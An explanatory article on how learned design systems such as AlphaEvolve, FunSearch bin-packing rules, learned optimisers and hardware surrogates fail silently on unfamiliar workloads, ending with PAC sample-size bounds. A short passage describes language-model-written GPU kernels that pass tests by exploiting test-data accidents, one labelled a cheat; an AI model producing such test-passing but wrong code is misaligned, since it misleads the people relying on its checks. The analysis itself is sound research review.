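# Out-of-distribution generalisation and silent failure in learned automated design systems

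## What learned design systems are and how their designs fail silently

A learned design system is a computer system that designs other computer systems, using components fitted to data or a search guided by a trained model. Its output, the design, might be a rule for assigning jobs to machines or a program for a graphics processor (GPU). Engineers have automated parts of this work for decades, with compilers that choose instructions and tuning programs that try one setting after another. Learned systems add a model that has learned from earlier examples which designs tend to do well. Publications on AI for computing systems grew more than twentyfold between 2017 and 2025, according to *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard survey of more than 275 papers.

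A workload is one task or input that a design must handle, with its sizes, parameters and data. Nobody can test a design on every workload it will have to handle, so the system works from a sample, and this causes most of the problems. A design fails silently when it passes every check its makers run but still gives wrong answers in use, or runs slower than the baseline, the known design it was meant to replace. Tschand and colleagues observe that many learned models perform poorly on new hardware architectures or unfamiliar workloads.

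### The design loop

Engineers first gather sample workloads. A proposer suggests a design, and an evaluator runs it on the samples and scores it. The system keeps the best designs, the proposer works from those, and after many rounds the top-scoring design goes into use.

The evaluator is usually the bottleneck. Tschand and colleagues find that, across the field, generating candidate designs has become fast while evaluating them remains "slow, expensive, noisy, or incomplete". In hardware design, scoring a single candidate can require a cycle-by-cycle simulation. Designers therefore often replace the evaluator with a surrogate, a learned model that predicts a design's quality without building or simulating it.

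The loop comes in three common forms, and the learned optimiser is the one furthest from what most people would call design. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters over and over to reduce its error, and the procedure that decides each adjustment is the optimiser. Most practitioners use a hand-written one such as Adam. A learned optimiser is an optimisation procedure whose update rule or settings somebody has fitted to sample problems. (The term has nothing to do with a trained model pursuing goals of its own.)

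Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, fitted a small network that takes gradient statistics and outputs the next step for each parameter. The sample workloads were four image-classification tasks, with images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and training runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. The proposer was a numerical procedure that adjusted the small network's weights, and the score was the average error over a run. Fitting took 4.5 GPU hours. Moudgil and colleagues then used the resulting rule to train a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the sample tasks, and found it stable and competitive with tuned baselines. They describe this as surprising because learned optimisers often fail outside the tasks they were fitted to. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, attribute part of this weakness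 to fitting on short runs, which often leaves learned optimisers unable to compete with hand-designed ones.

Hardware designers more often combine a surrogate with a search. High-level synthesis software turns C-like code into a circuit, and programmers steer it with annotations called pragmas, which set, for example, how many copies of a loop to lay out side by side. Each combination of pragmas gives a different design. In the usual arrangement, described in *Structure-augmented LLMs for High-Level Synthesis Pragma Optimization* (2026), researchers train a network on a graph of the program to predict speed and resource use, and the search then queries that network instead of the synthesis tool. *SNAC-Pack 2.0* (2026) designs neural networks together with the reprogrammable chips that run them. Synthesis or measurement on a device often takes minutes to hours per candidate, so SNAC-Pack uses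 a learned surrogate inside the search and keeps full synthesis for the final validation. It gets its predictions through a tool called rule4ml. *hls4ml* (2025) reports that one version of rule4ml, a small network trained on over 15,000 synthesis results, predicts within 10% of the true value in about 80% of test cases. That is accurate enough to guide a search, but the errors are larger in the remaining fifth of test cases.

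In the newest learned design systems, a language model writes candidate designs as programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version. The user supplies a working program with the replaceable parts marked, and a function that scores any modified program. In each round, the system draws earlier programs from a database, puts them and their scores in a prompt, and asks a language model for changes. It applies the changes, runs the scoring function and stores the result so that later prompts can include good programs. The system runs small, easy tests first to discard faulty candidates before they use much computing time.

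AlphaEvolve produced a scheduling rule for Google's data centres. The rule uses a waiting job's processor and memory needs and a machine's free capacity to calculate a priority for that machine, which the scheduler weighs when deciding where to place the job. Novikov and colleagues scored candidate rules in a simulator on historical snapshots of workloads, checked the winner on more recent data that the search had not seen, and rolled it out to every data centre. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator, and the rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed the system as a regular tool in the design of the company's AI chips and credited it with new rules for cache replacement and database storage. Google Cloud customers have had general access since July 2026,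 according to an update by Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google.

### What a score measures

Write c(d, w) for the time that design d takes on workload w, so that lower is better. With sample workloads w₁ to wₙ, the measured score of the design is its average over the sample:

(1/n) × [c(d, w₁) + c(d, w₂) + … + c(d, wₙ)]

Let P be the distribution of workloads, which describes what workloads occur and how often. The population performance of the design is the expected value of c(d, w) when w is drawn from P. Engineers have the measured score, but their electricity bill depends on the population performance.

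Two conditions connect the measured score to population performance. The first is that the sample workloads are drawn independently from one distribution, P, and that the workloads in use also come from P. The second is that nobody used the sample to choose the design. When both hold, the measured score approaches the population performance as the sample grows, and a generalisation bound limits how far apart they can plausibly be. The design loop breaks the second condition because it chooses designs by their scores on the sample. The first is also easily broken. For example, ten snapshots of a data centre taken on one afternoon are hardly independent draws.

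Even a fairly drawn sample can mislead if its average weights cases differently from real use. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, built a benchmark from traces of Alibaba's production servers, covering 30 operations in 440 input sizes and configurations ("shapes"). Five operations carried about 64% of the weight, which reflects their share of GPU time, and a single attention operation carried 36%. That attention operation accounts for only 25 of the 440 shapes, while a minor normalisation step accounts for 56 shapes and 2.5% of the weight. An average that counted every shape equally would give the normalisation step about 13% of the score, five times its share of the weight, and the attention operation less than 6%. A design could score very well on such an average by being fast on operations that take up little GPU time.

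Workload shift is a difference between the workloads used to make a design and those it handles in use. The mix of jobs may change while each kind of job stays the same, or a customer may bring a new kind of job. A test on recent data, like the one for AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, can detect shifts that happened before the test but not later ones.

Design-induced shift occurs when optimisation itself moves the search towards designs unlike those the surrogate was trained on. It can happen even when the workloads stay the same. A surrogate is reliable near its training designs but may be badly wrong elsewhere. *Diversity By Design* (2025) notes that the surrogate may overestimate designs outside its data and that ordinary optimisation algorithms can exploit this error. Because the search looks for the best predicted score, it moves towards designs the surrogate overrates.

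This happens with real hardware. *HFORD* (2026), on the design of tiny inductors for high-frequency chips, uses the term "optimization illusion" for a design that meets its target almost perfectly according to the surrogate but proves far off target in an electromagnetic simulation. The surrogate was accurate on held-out data, which resembles the training data, but the optimised design was unlike either. *A Surrogate Model for Variation-Aware Clock-Mesh Analysis and Design-Space Exploration* (2026) shows where such errors occur. A clock mesh is the grid of wires that carries the timing signal across a chip, with amplifiers called buffers spread over it. On a real processor design, the researchers varied the density of buffers from 0.1 to 0.9, with 20 random layouts at each setting, and compared the surrogate's predictions with circuit simulation. A surrogate trained on older benchmarks predicted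 well at densities within the range of its training data and poorly at the others, which a search could still select.

### Loud and silent failures

Many failures are loud, such as code that does not compile, a circuit that does not fit on the chip, or a program that crashes. *A3D* (Nallathambi, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to turn bottlenecks in scientific software into hardware accelerators, and tried many configurations for each. The share that passed synthesis ranged from 5.6% for one routine to 90.7% for another. Such failures waste computing time but do little other harm, because the loop detects them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that in an AlphaEvolve run, only correct, top-ranked programs go back into the database. Here "correct" means correct on the evaluator's tests. Because designs that fail a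 check are filtered out, any faults in the surviving designs are ones the checks could not find.

Some designs pass their tests but give wrong output on inputs the tests don't cover. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) examined the usual check for GPU programs, which compares their output with a reference at one fixed input size. One of its test programs computes softmax, a function that turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The program processes each row in blocks of fixed length and pads the last block if the row doesn't fill it. The padding should be minus infinity, which adds nothing to the total, but the faulty version pads with zero. Since the exponential of zero is one, each padded position adds one to the total, which makes the shares too small. The output is correct for a row of 256 numbers, which fills its block exactly,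 but wrong for a row of three. The program passed the fixed-size check and all ten cases with regular sizes, but failed six of ten with sizes chosen at the boundaries and 13 of 30 with random sizes.

Some of Sarkar's other faulty programs were wrong at nearly every size, for instance because of a missing factor of one half. The usual check passed those too because its tolerance was too loose. In total, it passed all nine of his faulty programs. Sarkar planted the faults himself, copying mistakes documented in code from language models, so his result shows which mistakes the usual check misses but not how often a given model makes them.

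A program can also depend on an accident of the test data. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of narrowness in GPU programs written by language models. A program may return its input unchanged because every test value happened to be positive, which gives wrong results on other valid inputs. Or it may be specialised to the tested sizes, like a GPT-5.5 program that ran 2.2 times as fast as the standard PyTorch library. *KernelBench-Verified* treats the first as a cheat and the second as legitimate, because it considers testing other sizes a measure of robustness instead of optimisation quality. That rule is reasonable for a benchmark, but someone who deploys the program where sizes vary needs the robustness too.

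Other faults can stay hidden until the hardware changes. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) reports that a language model wrote a program that reads memory beyond the end of its array. On current GPUs those reads return zeros and the tests pass, but this behaviour is not guaranteed on future GPUs.

A hardware design can have limits built into it from the sample it was developed on. The agents of Nallathambi and colleagues start from an application and one workload. They record the data flowing through the slow routine, fix its array sizes from those recordings with some room to spare (2,048 places where the recording had 168 atoms), and then remove bits from the number formats by trial and error as long as the results stay correct. A larger simulation may not fit the arrays. Larger values may overflow a number format that was wide enough for the recorded run, and unless somebody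 has built in an overflow check, the circuit will return a wrong number with no sign of an error.

The remaining kind of silent failure is correct output that arrives too slowly. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a bad ranking wastes capacity but never puts a job where it cannot run. Novikov and colleagues also evolved a rule for cutting large matrix multiplications into tiles, which affects the speed of the calculation but not its mathematics. They collected realistic input shapes from users, searched on half of them and evaluated on the other half, and report an average speed-up of 23%. Restricting a search in this way prevents wrong answers but not slow ones, and the 23% average could include shapes that run slower than before.

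### A two-workload example

A made-up case with two types of workload isolates this last kind of failure. The baseline takes time 1 on every workload. The learned design takes 1/3 on type A and 4 on type B, and its output is correct on both. If a share p of the workloads is of type B, the learned design's mean time is

(1 − p) × 1/3 + p × 4 = 1/3 + (11/3) × p

| Share of type B | Mean time, baseline | Mean time, learned design |
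|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.52 |
| 18% (exactly 2/11) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.17 |

At 5% type B, the learned design is nearly twice as fast as the baseline, so any sensible engineer would adopt it. At 50%, it is more than twice as slow, even though the design and its speed on each type are unchanged, because the share of type B has passed the break-even point of about 18%. Real GPU programs can behave like this, running faster than the baseline on the sizes their makers measured and slower on a new one.

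A small sample can miss type B altogether. Twenty independent draws from the 5% mix contain no type B workload about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power 20), and the measured score is then 0.33 when the population performance is 0.52. That error is modest and shrinks with more samples. The loss at 50% is much larger, and more samples from the 5% mix would not reveal it, because they would only bring the measured score closer to 0.52.

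Testing the output does not reveal the failure, because every answer is right. Speed measurements can also mislead if someone averages the wrong quantity. The learned design runs at 3 times the baseline's speed on type A and a quarter of its speed on type B. On an even mix of the two, the average speed-up is about 1.6, but the whole workload takes more than twice as long as with the baseline.

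## How learned designs have performed on workloads they were not made for

Bin packing provides some of the clearest measurements of how learned designs perform when the workload changes, because the designs are a few lines of code that anyone can rerun. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go straight into a bin of fixed capacity. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Assigning jobs to machines in a cluster is much the same task. Each sequence of items is one workload, and the usual baseline is Best-Fit, a hand-written rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it.

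### Bin-packing rules evolved by language models

In 2023 Google DeepMind published FunSearch, a forerunner of AlphaEvolve, and used it to evolve a bin-packing rule that ranks the bins for each new item. A 2024 system called Evolution of Heuristics did the same with far fewer calls to the language model. Rules from both systems beat Best-Fit in their developers' tests, but those tests were narrow. Evolution of Heuristics was tested on 30 sequences, all with item sizes drawn from a single Weibull distribution (a bell-like curve common in scheduling studies).

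Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, ran five evolved rules and five hand-written ones on 6,064 sequences from 12 datasets. They left out two datasets that matched the data used to evolve some of the rules. Their main score was the percentage of bins a rule used beyond a lower bound, the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin. Best-Fit came first. A FunSearch rule they call FS1 came second, close behind Best-Fit on most datasets but never the outright winner on one. Another FunSearch rule, FSW, came tenth and last, with an average excess of 113% against 5.85% for Best-Fit. (The paper contradicts itself on eighth place: the results section gives it to a third FunSearch rule, FS2, and the conclusion gives it to the Evolution of Heuristics rule.)

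FSW performs very well on the workloads it was made for. On Weibull sequences of 10,000 items, its excess was 0.37%, while Best-Fit's was 4.00%. But FSW came last even on a Weibull dataset in the benchmark suite that had different parameters.

Sim and colleagues then varied the order of the items while drawing every size uniformly between 20 and 100. For each rule, they searched for 100 sequences on which it beat all the others. They found none for one hand-written rule, which left 900 sequences. They then counted how often each rule came within 1% of the winner on sequences it had not won. FS2, which had performed poorly on the benchmark suite, led with 28%, ahead of FS1 with 20% and Best-Fit with 12%. FunSearch had evolved FS1 and FS2 on the same range of sizes, so these rules probably cope with new orderings but not with new sizes.

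Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what FS1 had learned from its sample, in which bins hold 150 units and items measure 20 to 100. FS1 first looks for a bin in which the item would leave at most 7 units free. If there is none, it takes a bin in which more than 21 units would stay free, and an empty bin always qualifies, so it never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units.

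Avoiding small gaps makes sense when no item is smaller than 20 units, because a gap of 15 can never be filled. Suppose an item of size 45 arrives and a bin has 60 units free. Best-Fit may put the item there and waste the last 15 units, while FS1 keeps the bin for an item that fits better. If the workload also contained items of size 10, one could go in the 15-unit gap, and FS1 would be opening new bins unnecessarily.

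Saving bins for later items also helps only if enough of those items arrive to fill them. FS1 lost its advantage over Best-Fit on sequences of fewer than 90 items, where it used more bins on average even when item sizes came from the distribution it was evolved on.

FSW relies on a similar principle, but this is hard to see in its code. The last line of the function subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez could not predict the rule's behaviour from the formula, so they compared its choices with those of a simpler rule, item by item. They found that FSW places an item in a bin that it fits perfectly if there is one, otherwise in a bin with more than about 20 units to spare, and otherwise in a new bin. The number 20 does not appear in the code. An engineer who reviewed FSW before using it would have had little chance of noticing that it relies on small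 items being rare.

Herrmann and Pallez turned the principle into a rule with two adjustable thresholds. The rule accepts a gap of at most a, refuses gaps between a and b, and otherwise uses an ordinary rule. With a = 5 and b = 24, it used 0.71% fewer bins than FS1 on FS1's distribution. With a = 1 and b = 21, it beat FSW by 0.12% and the Evolution of Heuristics rule by 0.15% on theirs. The last two margins are tiny, but the whole exercise, including choosing the thresholds, took minutes on a laptop. Sim and colleagues quote an estimate that a FunSearch experiment costs roughly $800 to $1,400.

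The simple rules don't transfer by themselves either. Herrmann and Pallez chose the thresholds separately for each distribution, and they acknowledge that a version with fixed thresholds is as specialised as the evolved rules. If all the items are small, the fixed version can use up to c/(c − b) times the best possible number of bins, where c is the bin capacity. For c = 100 and b = 21, that is about 27% too many. However, the simple rules make their assumption visible and are easy to refit when the workload changes.

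Sim and colleagues retuned the constants in the evolved rules on fresh sequences from each rule's original distribution. The average excess over the suite changed by at most 2.5%. They suggest that no amount of tuning would help rules this specialised, but the experiment did not test whether tuning on the new workloads would work.

### Learned optimisers on larger models and longer runs

Learned optimisers have to generalise further from the tasks they were fitted on, because fitting one means training many networks from start to finish, which is practical only with small networks and short runs. The largest attempt to get around this problem was VeLO, which Metz and colleagues at Google built in 2022. They fitted it on thousands of varied tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is Google's AI chip). According to Moudgil and colleagues, whose competing optimiser Celo2 appeared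 in February 2026, VeLO did not generalise to models of more than 600 million parameters. On Atari games, where the network learns by playing, scores also stopped improving at a much lower level than with AdamW, a standard hand-written optimiser, as the original VeLO paper had already reported.

Celo2 stayed stable at 1.3 billion parameters after being fitted with far less compute than VeLO, but the comparison somewhat favours Celo2. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates for Celo2 on each task and kept the best, whereas VeLO ran in its default mode, in which it sets its own step size. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters, and choosing it is much of the work VeLO was meant to automate.

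Leaving that choice to a person seems to be a large part of why Celo2 transfers. Its predecessor Celo, described by Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet*, learned an update rule first, froze it, and then learned a schedule for the step size. They report that Celo beat 15 hand-designed optimisers on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks after 24 GPU-hours of fitting. The Celo2 paper says that Celo nevertheless failed on large-scale tasks, and blames the learned schedule. Celo2 therefore learns only the direction of the update and fixes its size:

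new parameters = old parameters − η × Δ / rms(Δ)

Here Δ is the output of the small learned network, rms(Δ) is its root-mean-square size, and η is the learning rate that the user picks. However large or small the raw output is on an unfamiliar model, the division brings it back to a standard size. (Celo2 also applies a hand-designed step that balances the directions within each weight matrix, and leaves some parameters to Adam.)

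Moudgil and colleagues measured what each choice contributed by training a 30-million-parameter language model with a simpler version of Celo2. The version with every feature reached a validation loss of 3.812, where lower is better. Without the division, the loss was 3.961. Adding the division only after fitting was slightly worse than leaving it out, at 3.992, so the network has to learn with the division in place. Task augmentation had a larger effect. It multiplies the parameters of the sample networks by a random factor during fitting, which turns four tasks into many. Without it, the loss rose to 4.417. Increasing the units per layer from four to eight improved the result, but 16 and 32 units did worse than eight.

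These measurements slightly weaken the claim that language modelling was an unseen workload. Celo2 was not trained on a language task, but its developers used results on one to compare design choices. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was much larger than any in those comparisons, but training it was the same kind of task.

Errors also build up over long runs, because an optimiser's small mistake at step 10 changes the network it has to update at step 11. Huang and colleagues argue that the usual way of fitting learned optimisers makes this worse, because every practice run starts from a fresh network and most of the computing time goes into the easy early steps. Their method, ELO, saves the network at the point of lowest loss in a practice run and often starts the next run there. On its own this made the fitting unstable, because the optimiser was given hard situations before it had learned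 to handle easy ones. ELO therefore has the optimiser imitate a hand-written one at first and gradually lets it take over.

The method was tested on two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, each trained for 50,000 steps on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The optimiser small_fc is an older and simpler design than Celo2.

| Optimiser | ResNet-50 accuracy | ViT-B/16 accuracy |
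|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| small_fc | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| small_fc fitted with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 fitted with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Over the same number of steps, the same small_fc rule finished about 10 points behind AdamW on one architecture and 42 behind on the other, so run length alone doesn't explain the failure. ELO fixed most of the failure without changing the form of the optimiser or the four tiny tasks used to fit it, which suggests that the fitting procedure caused much of the problem.

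Scaling to larger models remains a weakness. On language models of 30 and 124 million parameters, Celo2 fitted with ELO beat both AdamW and Muon, a newer hand-written optimiser, but at 1.3 billion parameters Muon was best. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They suggest combining ELO with μP, a set of rules for adjusting a network's initial weights and step sizes as it gets wider. Larger language models are usually both wider and deeper, so published tests rarely separate the two effects, and it is hard to say which causes the remaining gap.

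Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, restrict the learned part in another way. Their optimiser stores averages of past gradients over different stretches of time, and the learned network only decides how much weight each average gets, so every update is a mixture of directions that the training run itself produced. They fitted it on runs of 160 steps and used it for 100,000 steps on a small language model, where it reached a loss of 3.463, compared with 3.810 for Adam. When they limited its memory to the last 63 gradients, as in fitting, it remained stable but its loss was 3.824, so its advantage on this task came from the longer memory.

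This test is easier than those for Celo2 and ELO because all the target models are small, Adam ran with default settings, and Adam also handled the language models' input and output layers in the learned optimizer's runs. On the second language model, the learned optimizer reached a loss of 4.250, compared with 4.268 for Adam, but each step took 2.3 times as long. A user with a fixed amount of computing time might well do better with Adam.

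### Selectors that choose among known optimisers

A more cautious approach is to learn when to use each existing optimiser, without changing the optimisers themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning to Choose Optimizers*, van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa (2026) trained a selector that monitors an optimisation run, picks one of four established methods, and sets how long to run it before choosing again. They trained it on 100 mathematical functions from three versions of BBOB, a standard benchmark. On 100 other functions from the same source, the selector reached more targets than any of the four methods alone, except with very small budgets.

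They then ran it on three other benchmark suites. It still beat every individual method on the 2005 suite, but on the 2013 and 2017 suites it did no better than a schedule that picked methods at random.

Van der Schelling and colleagues call this robustness. They argue that a selector had little to gain on those two suites, because the best choice for each function was only slightly better than the best single method. This is fair, and the selector did perform close to the best single method. But so did the random schedule, so the learned part contributed nothing there. The selector's success on the workloads it was made for was also partly due to how those workloads were chosen, since they had picked the four methods and the training functions together to make the possible gain from selection as large as they could.

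The result does show an advantage of choosing among known methods. A poor choice wastes some of the budget, but the run continues with a working optimiser and can recover. On a small classification task unlike anything in training, the selector began with a badly suited genetic algorithm, later switched to a gradient-based method, and still reached its targets. FSW cannot recover in this way once it has opened too many bins.

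An earlier selector, also trained on BBOB, did worse. Van der Schelling and colleagues note that it did not transfer to a collection called Nevergrad. The selector's developers attributed this to the low similarity between the two collections.

### What "unseen workload" means in accelerator design

Papers on hardware accelerators often claim good results on unseen workloads, but what this means depends on how the system describes a workload. *AIRCHITECT V2* (Seo, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to recommend hardware for one layer of a neural network. The network treats the layer as a multiplication of an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix. It takes as input the three sizes and one of three patterns for moving data through the chip, and it outputs a number of processing units and a buffer size. The paper reports that the recommended hardware ran unseen models 1.7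 times faster.

There are 256 × 1,677 × 1,185 × 3 possible inputs, or about 1.5 billion. The dataset contains about 100,000 workloads, less than 0.01% of that total, so almost any input picked at random is absent from the dataset. A new language model is represented as a list of such inputs. Its layer sizes may be close to those in the training data, in which case the network only has to interpolate.

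Ghosh, Moitra and colleagues (2026) also describe a workload by three matrix sizes in *DiffAxE*. They evaluated their system, which generates hardware designs for a requested performance, on 600 workloads, whereas earlier work typically used about 70. The larger test covers many more combinations of sizes, but it can't cover differences that the sizes don't capture, such as matrices full of zeros that the hardware could skip, or operations that aren't matrix multiplications. Two workloads that differ only in these ways would get the same recommendation.

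How a model combines its inputs also matters. DiffAxE includes a performance predictor that computes one number from the workload and another from the hardware, then adds them. The hardware design that scores best for one workload therefore scores best for all of them. The predictor alone cannot represent the made-up design in the two-workload example, which is fast on type A and slow on type B. Ghosh and colleagues use the predictor to organise the space of designs and a second model, which receives the workload as an input, to generate the hardware, so any adaptation to a new workload has to come from the second model.

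### The dispute over Google's chip placement

The best-known claim of transfer in hardware design concerns placement, the step of deciding where each component goes on a chip. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward, to train an agent that places large memory blocks one at a time. The reward combines estimates of wire length and crowding. They trained the agent first on sections of earlier Google chips, then further on each new section. They reported that it produced layouts at least as good as those of human engineers in under six hours, and that it did better on new sections after training on more old ones.

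Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested the method on openly available chip designs, using Google's published code and their own reconstruction of the missing parts. They trained the agent from scratch on each design, with no pre-training on earlier chips. Simulated annealing, a random search method from the 1980s, usually beat the agent.

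In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that the replication omitted the step on which the method depends, used much less computing power, stopped training too early and relied on older chip technologies. They also pointed out that Google had since used the system for several generations of its AI chips.

The replication provides little evidence about transfer because its agent had not been trained on earlier chips. It does cast doubt on how well the agent performs without that training. Google's evidence addresses transfer directly, but it comes from private designs, so outsiders cannot rerun the experiments. A company's successive chips also probably resemble each other more than they resemble another company's chips. Google released a pre-trained agent in 2024 but not the chip designs it was trained on.

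Even if Google is right, its result differs in kind from the bin-packing results because the agent keeps training on each new chip, using the reward to correct its mistakes. Success would mean that training on earlier chips gives the agent a useful head start, whereas FSW had to handle new workloads without any changes.

### Why the results are hard to compare

Researchers have no common measure of how far a new workload is from the old ones. Moudgil and colleagues use model size and run length, testing their learned optimiser on models a million times larger and runs 25 times longer than those it was trained on. Neither measure predicts failure well. VeLO, another learned optimiser, coped with models of hundreds of millions of parameters but stagnated on Atari games, where the networks are small.

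Sim and colleagues took a more general approach, treating each sequence of items as a time series. They calculated 209 statistical features, kept ten, and used those to plot the sequences on a two-dimensional map. Rules evolved on Weibull data and rules evolved on uniform data performed best in different regions of the map. But every sequence had item sizes between 20 and 100, so the map can't show the effect of the change in sizes that probably reduced performance most in the benchmark.

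A useful measure of how much a workload has changed may have to depend on the design. Lowering the smallest item from 20 to 10 is a minor change by most standards and would barely affect Best-Fit, but it removes the reason for FS1 to avoid gaps of 8 to 21 units. Nobody could have known that this change mattered until Herrmann and Pallez analysed FS1 in detail, and few learned designs are studied that closely.

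The published record is also a poor guide to how often learned designs fail. The paper on Celo's successor first reported Celo's failure on large tasks, and many readers learned of VeLO's size limit from papers on its competitors. An independent team found the bin-packing failures by rerunning other people's rules. A company that tries a learned design on its own workload, finds it slower than the baseline and drops it has little reason to publish the result, so the failure rate could be well above what these studies suggest.

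## Bounds for algorithms chosen from a family

An algorithm can score well on a small sample of workloads by luck, even when later workloads come from the same distribution. In *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, Gupta and Roughgarden (2015) worked out how many workloads a developer needs to make such luck unlikely. Much of the later theory of data-driven algorithm design uses their model.

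In this model, workloads come independently from one unknown distribution P. The developer fixes a family of algorithms in advance, measures them on n workloads from P and picks the one with the best measured score. Each run's score lies between 0 and some maximum H. For running times, Balcan (2020), in *Data-driven Algorithm Design*, suggests using the time-out as H, since a run cut off after 60 seconds can't score above 60.

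Gupta and Roughgarden give the example of the 2016 auction in which the US communications regulator bought back licences from television stations. A simple rule set the order in which stations dropped out of the auction and kept their licences. It favoured valuable stations and penalised those that interfered with many others. The auction's designers could have combined these two criteria in many ways, and they chose one by trying rules on synthetic examples that they thought representative. Gupta and Roughgarden suggest that their bounds justify this trial and error after the fact, if the family of rules is simple enough. But the justification also requires the synthetic examples to follow the same distribution as the real auction, and testing more of them could not establish that.

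### From one algorithm to many

Suppose first that there is only one algorithm, and that the developer chose it before looking at the sample. Its costs on n independent workloads are n independent numbers between 0 and H, and in the average the high ones and the low ones largely cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often they fail to. The probability that the measured score looks better than the population performance by ε or more is at most

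exp(−2nε²/H²)

If the margin is a tenth of the range, ε is 0.1H and the expression becomes exp(−0.02n), which falls to 5% at n = 150. So 150 workloads are enough to trust one fixed algorithm's score to within a tenth of the range, with 95% confidence.

That figure no longer applies if the developer tries 1,000 algorithms on the same 150 workloads and keeps the one that scores best. Each algorithm has up to a 5% chance of looking better on those workloads than it really is by more than the margin. On average, this could happen to as many as 50 of the algorithms, and choosing the best score favours them.

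The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, so for a family of N algorithms the chance that any of them gets a flattering sample is at most N × exp(−2nε²/H²). Setting this equal to δ, the risk the developer will accept, and solving for n gives

n = (H²/2ε²) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

For 1,000 algorithms this comes to about 500 workloads, and for a million to about 840. Each tenfold increase in the size of the family adds only 115 workloads. With that many workloads, the margin holds for all N algorithms at once with probability 1 − δ, so it holds for whichever one the developer picks, by whatever method. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality alone, the union bound therefore remains valid when the developer chooses a design by its score, provided that they fixed the family before seeing the sample.

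Gupta and Roughgarden also show that the algorithm with the best measured score is within 2ε of the best algorithm in the family. The chosen algorithm may perform ε worse than its score, and the best algorithm's score may be ε worse than its true performance, so the errors can add up to 2ε. The guarantee requires the margin to hold in both directions, which takes about 35 more workloads. It also requires the developer to find the best score in the whole family, which is easy with 1,000 algorithms but impossible with most families of programs.

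A tenth of the range is a coarse margin, and halving it takes four times as many workloads. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Estimating capacity to within 0.7% of its full range would take about 200 times as many workloads as estimating it to within 10%. A generous time-out has a similar effect. If typical runs take one second and the time-out is 60, a tenth of the range is six seconds, which is useless for comparing two algorithms. (Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst about how widely the costs vary, so the real error is often smaller.)

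### Families with continuous settings

Many algorithms have a parameter that can take infinitely many values, so the family has infinitely many members and ln N is infinite. Balcan's example is the knapsack problem, where the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items into a limited capacity. A greedy method gives an item of value v and size s the score v/s^ρ, where ρ can be any number ≥ 0, then goes through the items from highest score to lowest and packs each one that still fits. With ρ = 0 it ranks items by value alone, and with ρ = 1 by value per unit of size.

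What matters is how many different patterns of results the family can produce, and theorists measure this by its pseudo-dimension, usually written d. (This d is a number, unlike the design d in the formula for the measured score.) Take a set of workloads and choose a pass mark for each. Every algorithm in the family then passes some of the workloads and fails the others. If the family contains an algorithm for every possible combination of passes and failures, it can fit that set whatever the workloads are like, and a good fit proves nothing. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set for which some choice of pass marks makes this possible. A sufficient sample size is

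n = C × (H/ε)² × (d + ln(1/δ))

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. The formula has the same form as the one for a finite family, with d in place of ln N. A finite family has a pseudo-dimension of at most log₂ N, because producing 2^d combinations takes at least 2^d algorithms.

For the knapsack method, d is small. As ρ increases from zero on a workload of 100 items, the packing can change only when two items swap places in the ranking, and any given pair swaps at most once. There are 4,950 pairs, so the range of ρ splits into at most 4,951 intervals. Within each interval the method packs the same items, so its performance on this workload is piecewise constant in ρ.

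With m workloads there are at most 4,950m + 1 intervals, and therefore at most that many combinations of passes and failures. Producing all 2^m possible combinations requires at least 2^m intervals. At m = 16 that is 65,536, below the limit of 79,201, but at m = 17 it is 131,072, above the limit of 84,151. The pseudo-dimension d is therefore at most 16. For workloads of 1,000 items the same calculation gives 23, because the bound on d grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

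In *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?*, Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues (2021) extended this argument to algorithms with several settings. They require that, for each workload, a limited number of boundaries divide the space of settings into regions, and that performance follows a simple formula within each region. The pseudo-dimension then depends on the complexity of the boundaries and formulas, and on the logarithm of the number of boundaries. Their bounds hold however the developer tunes the settings, by hand or automatically.

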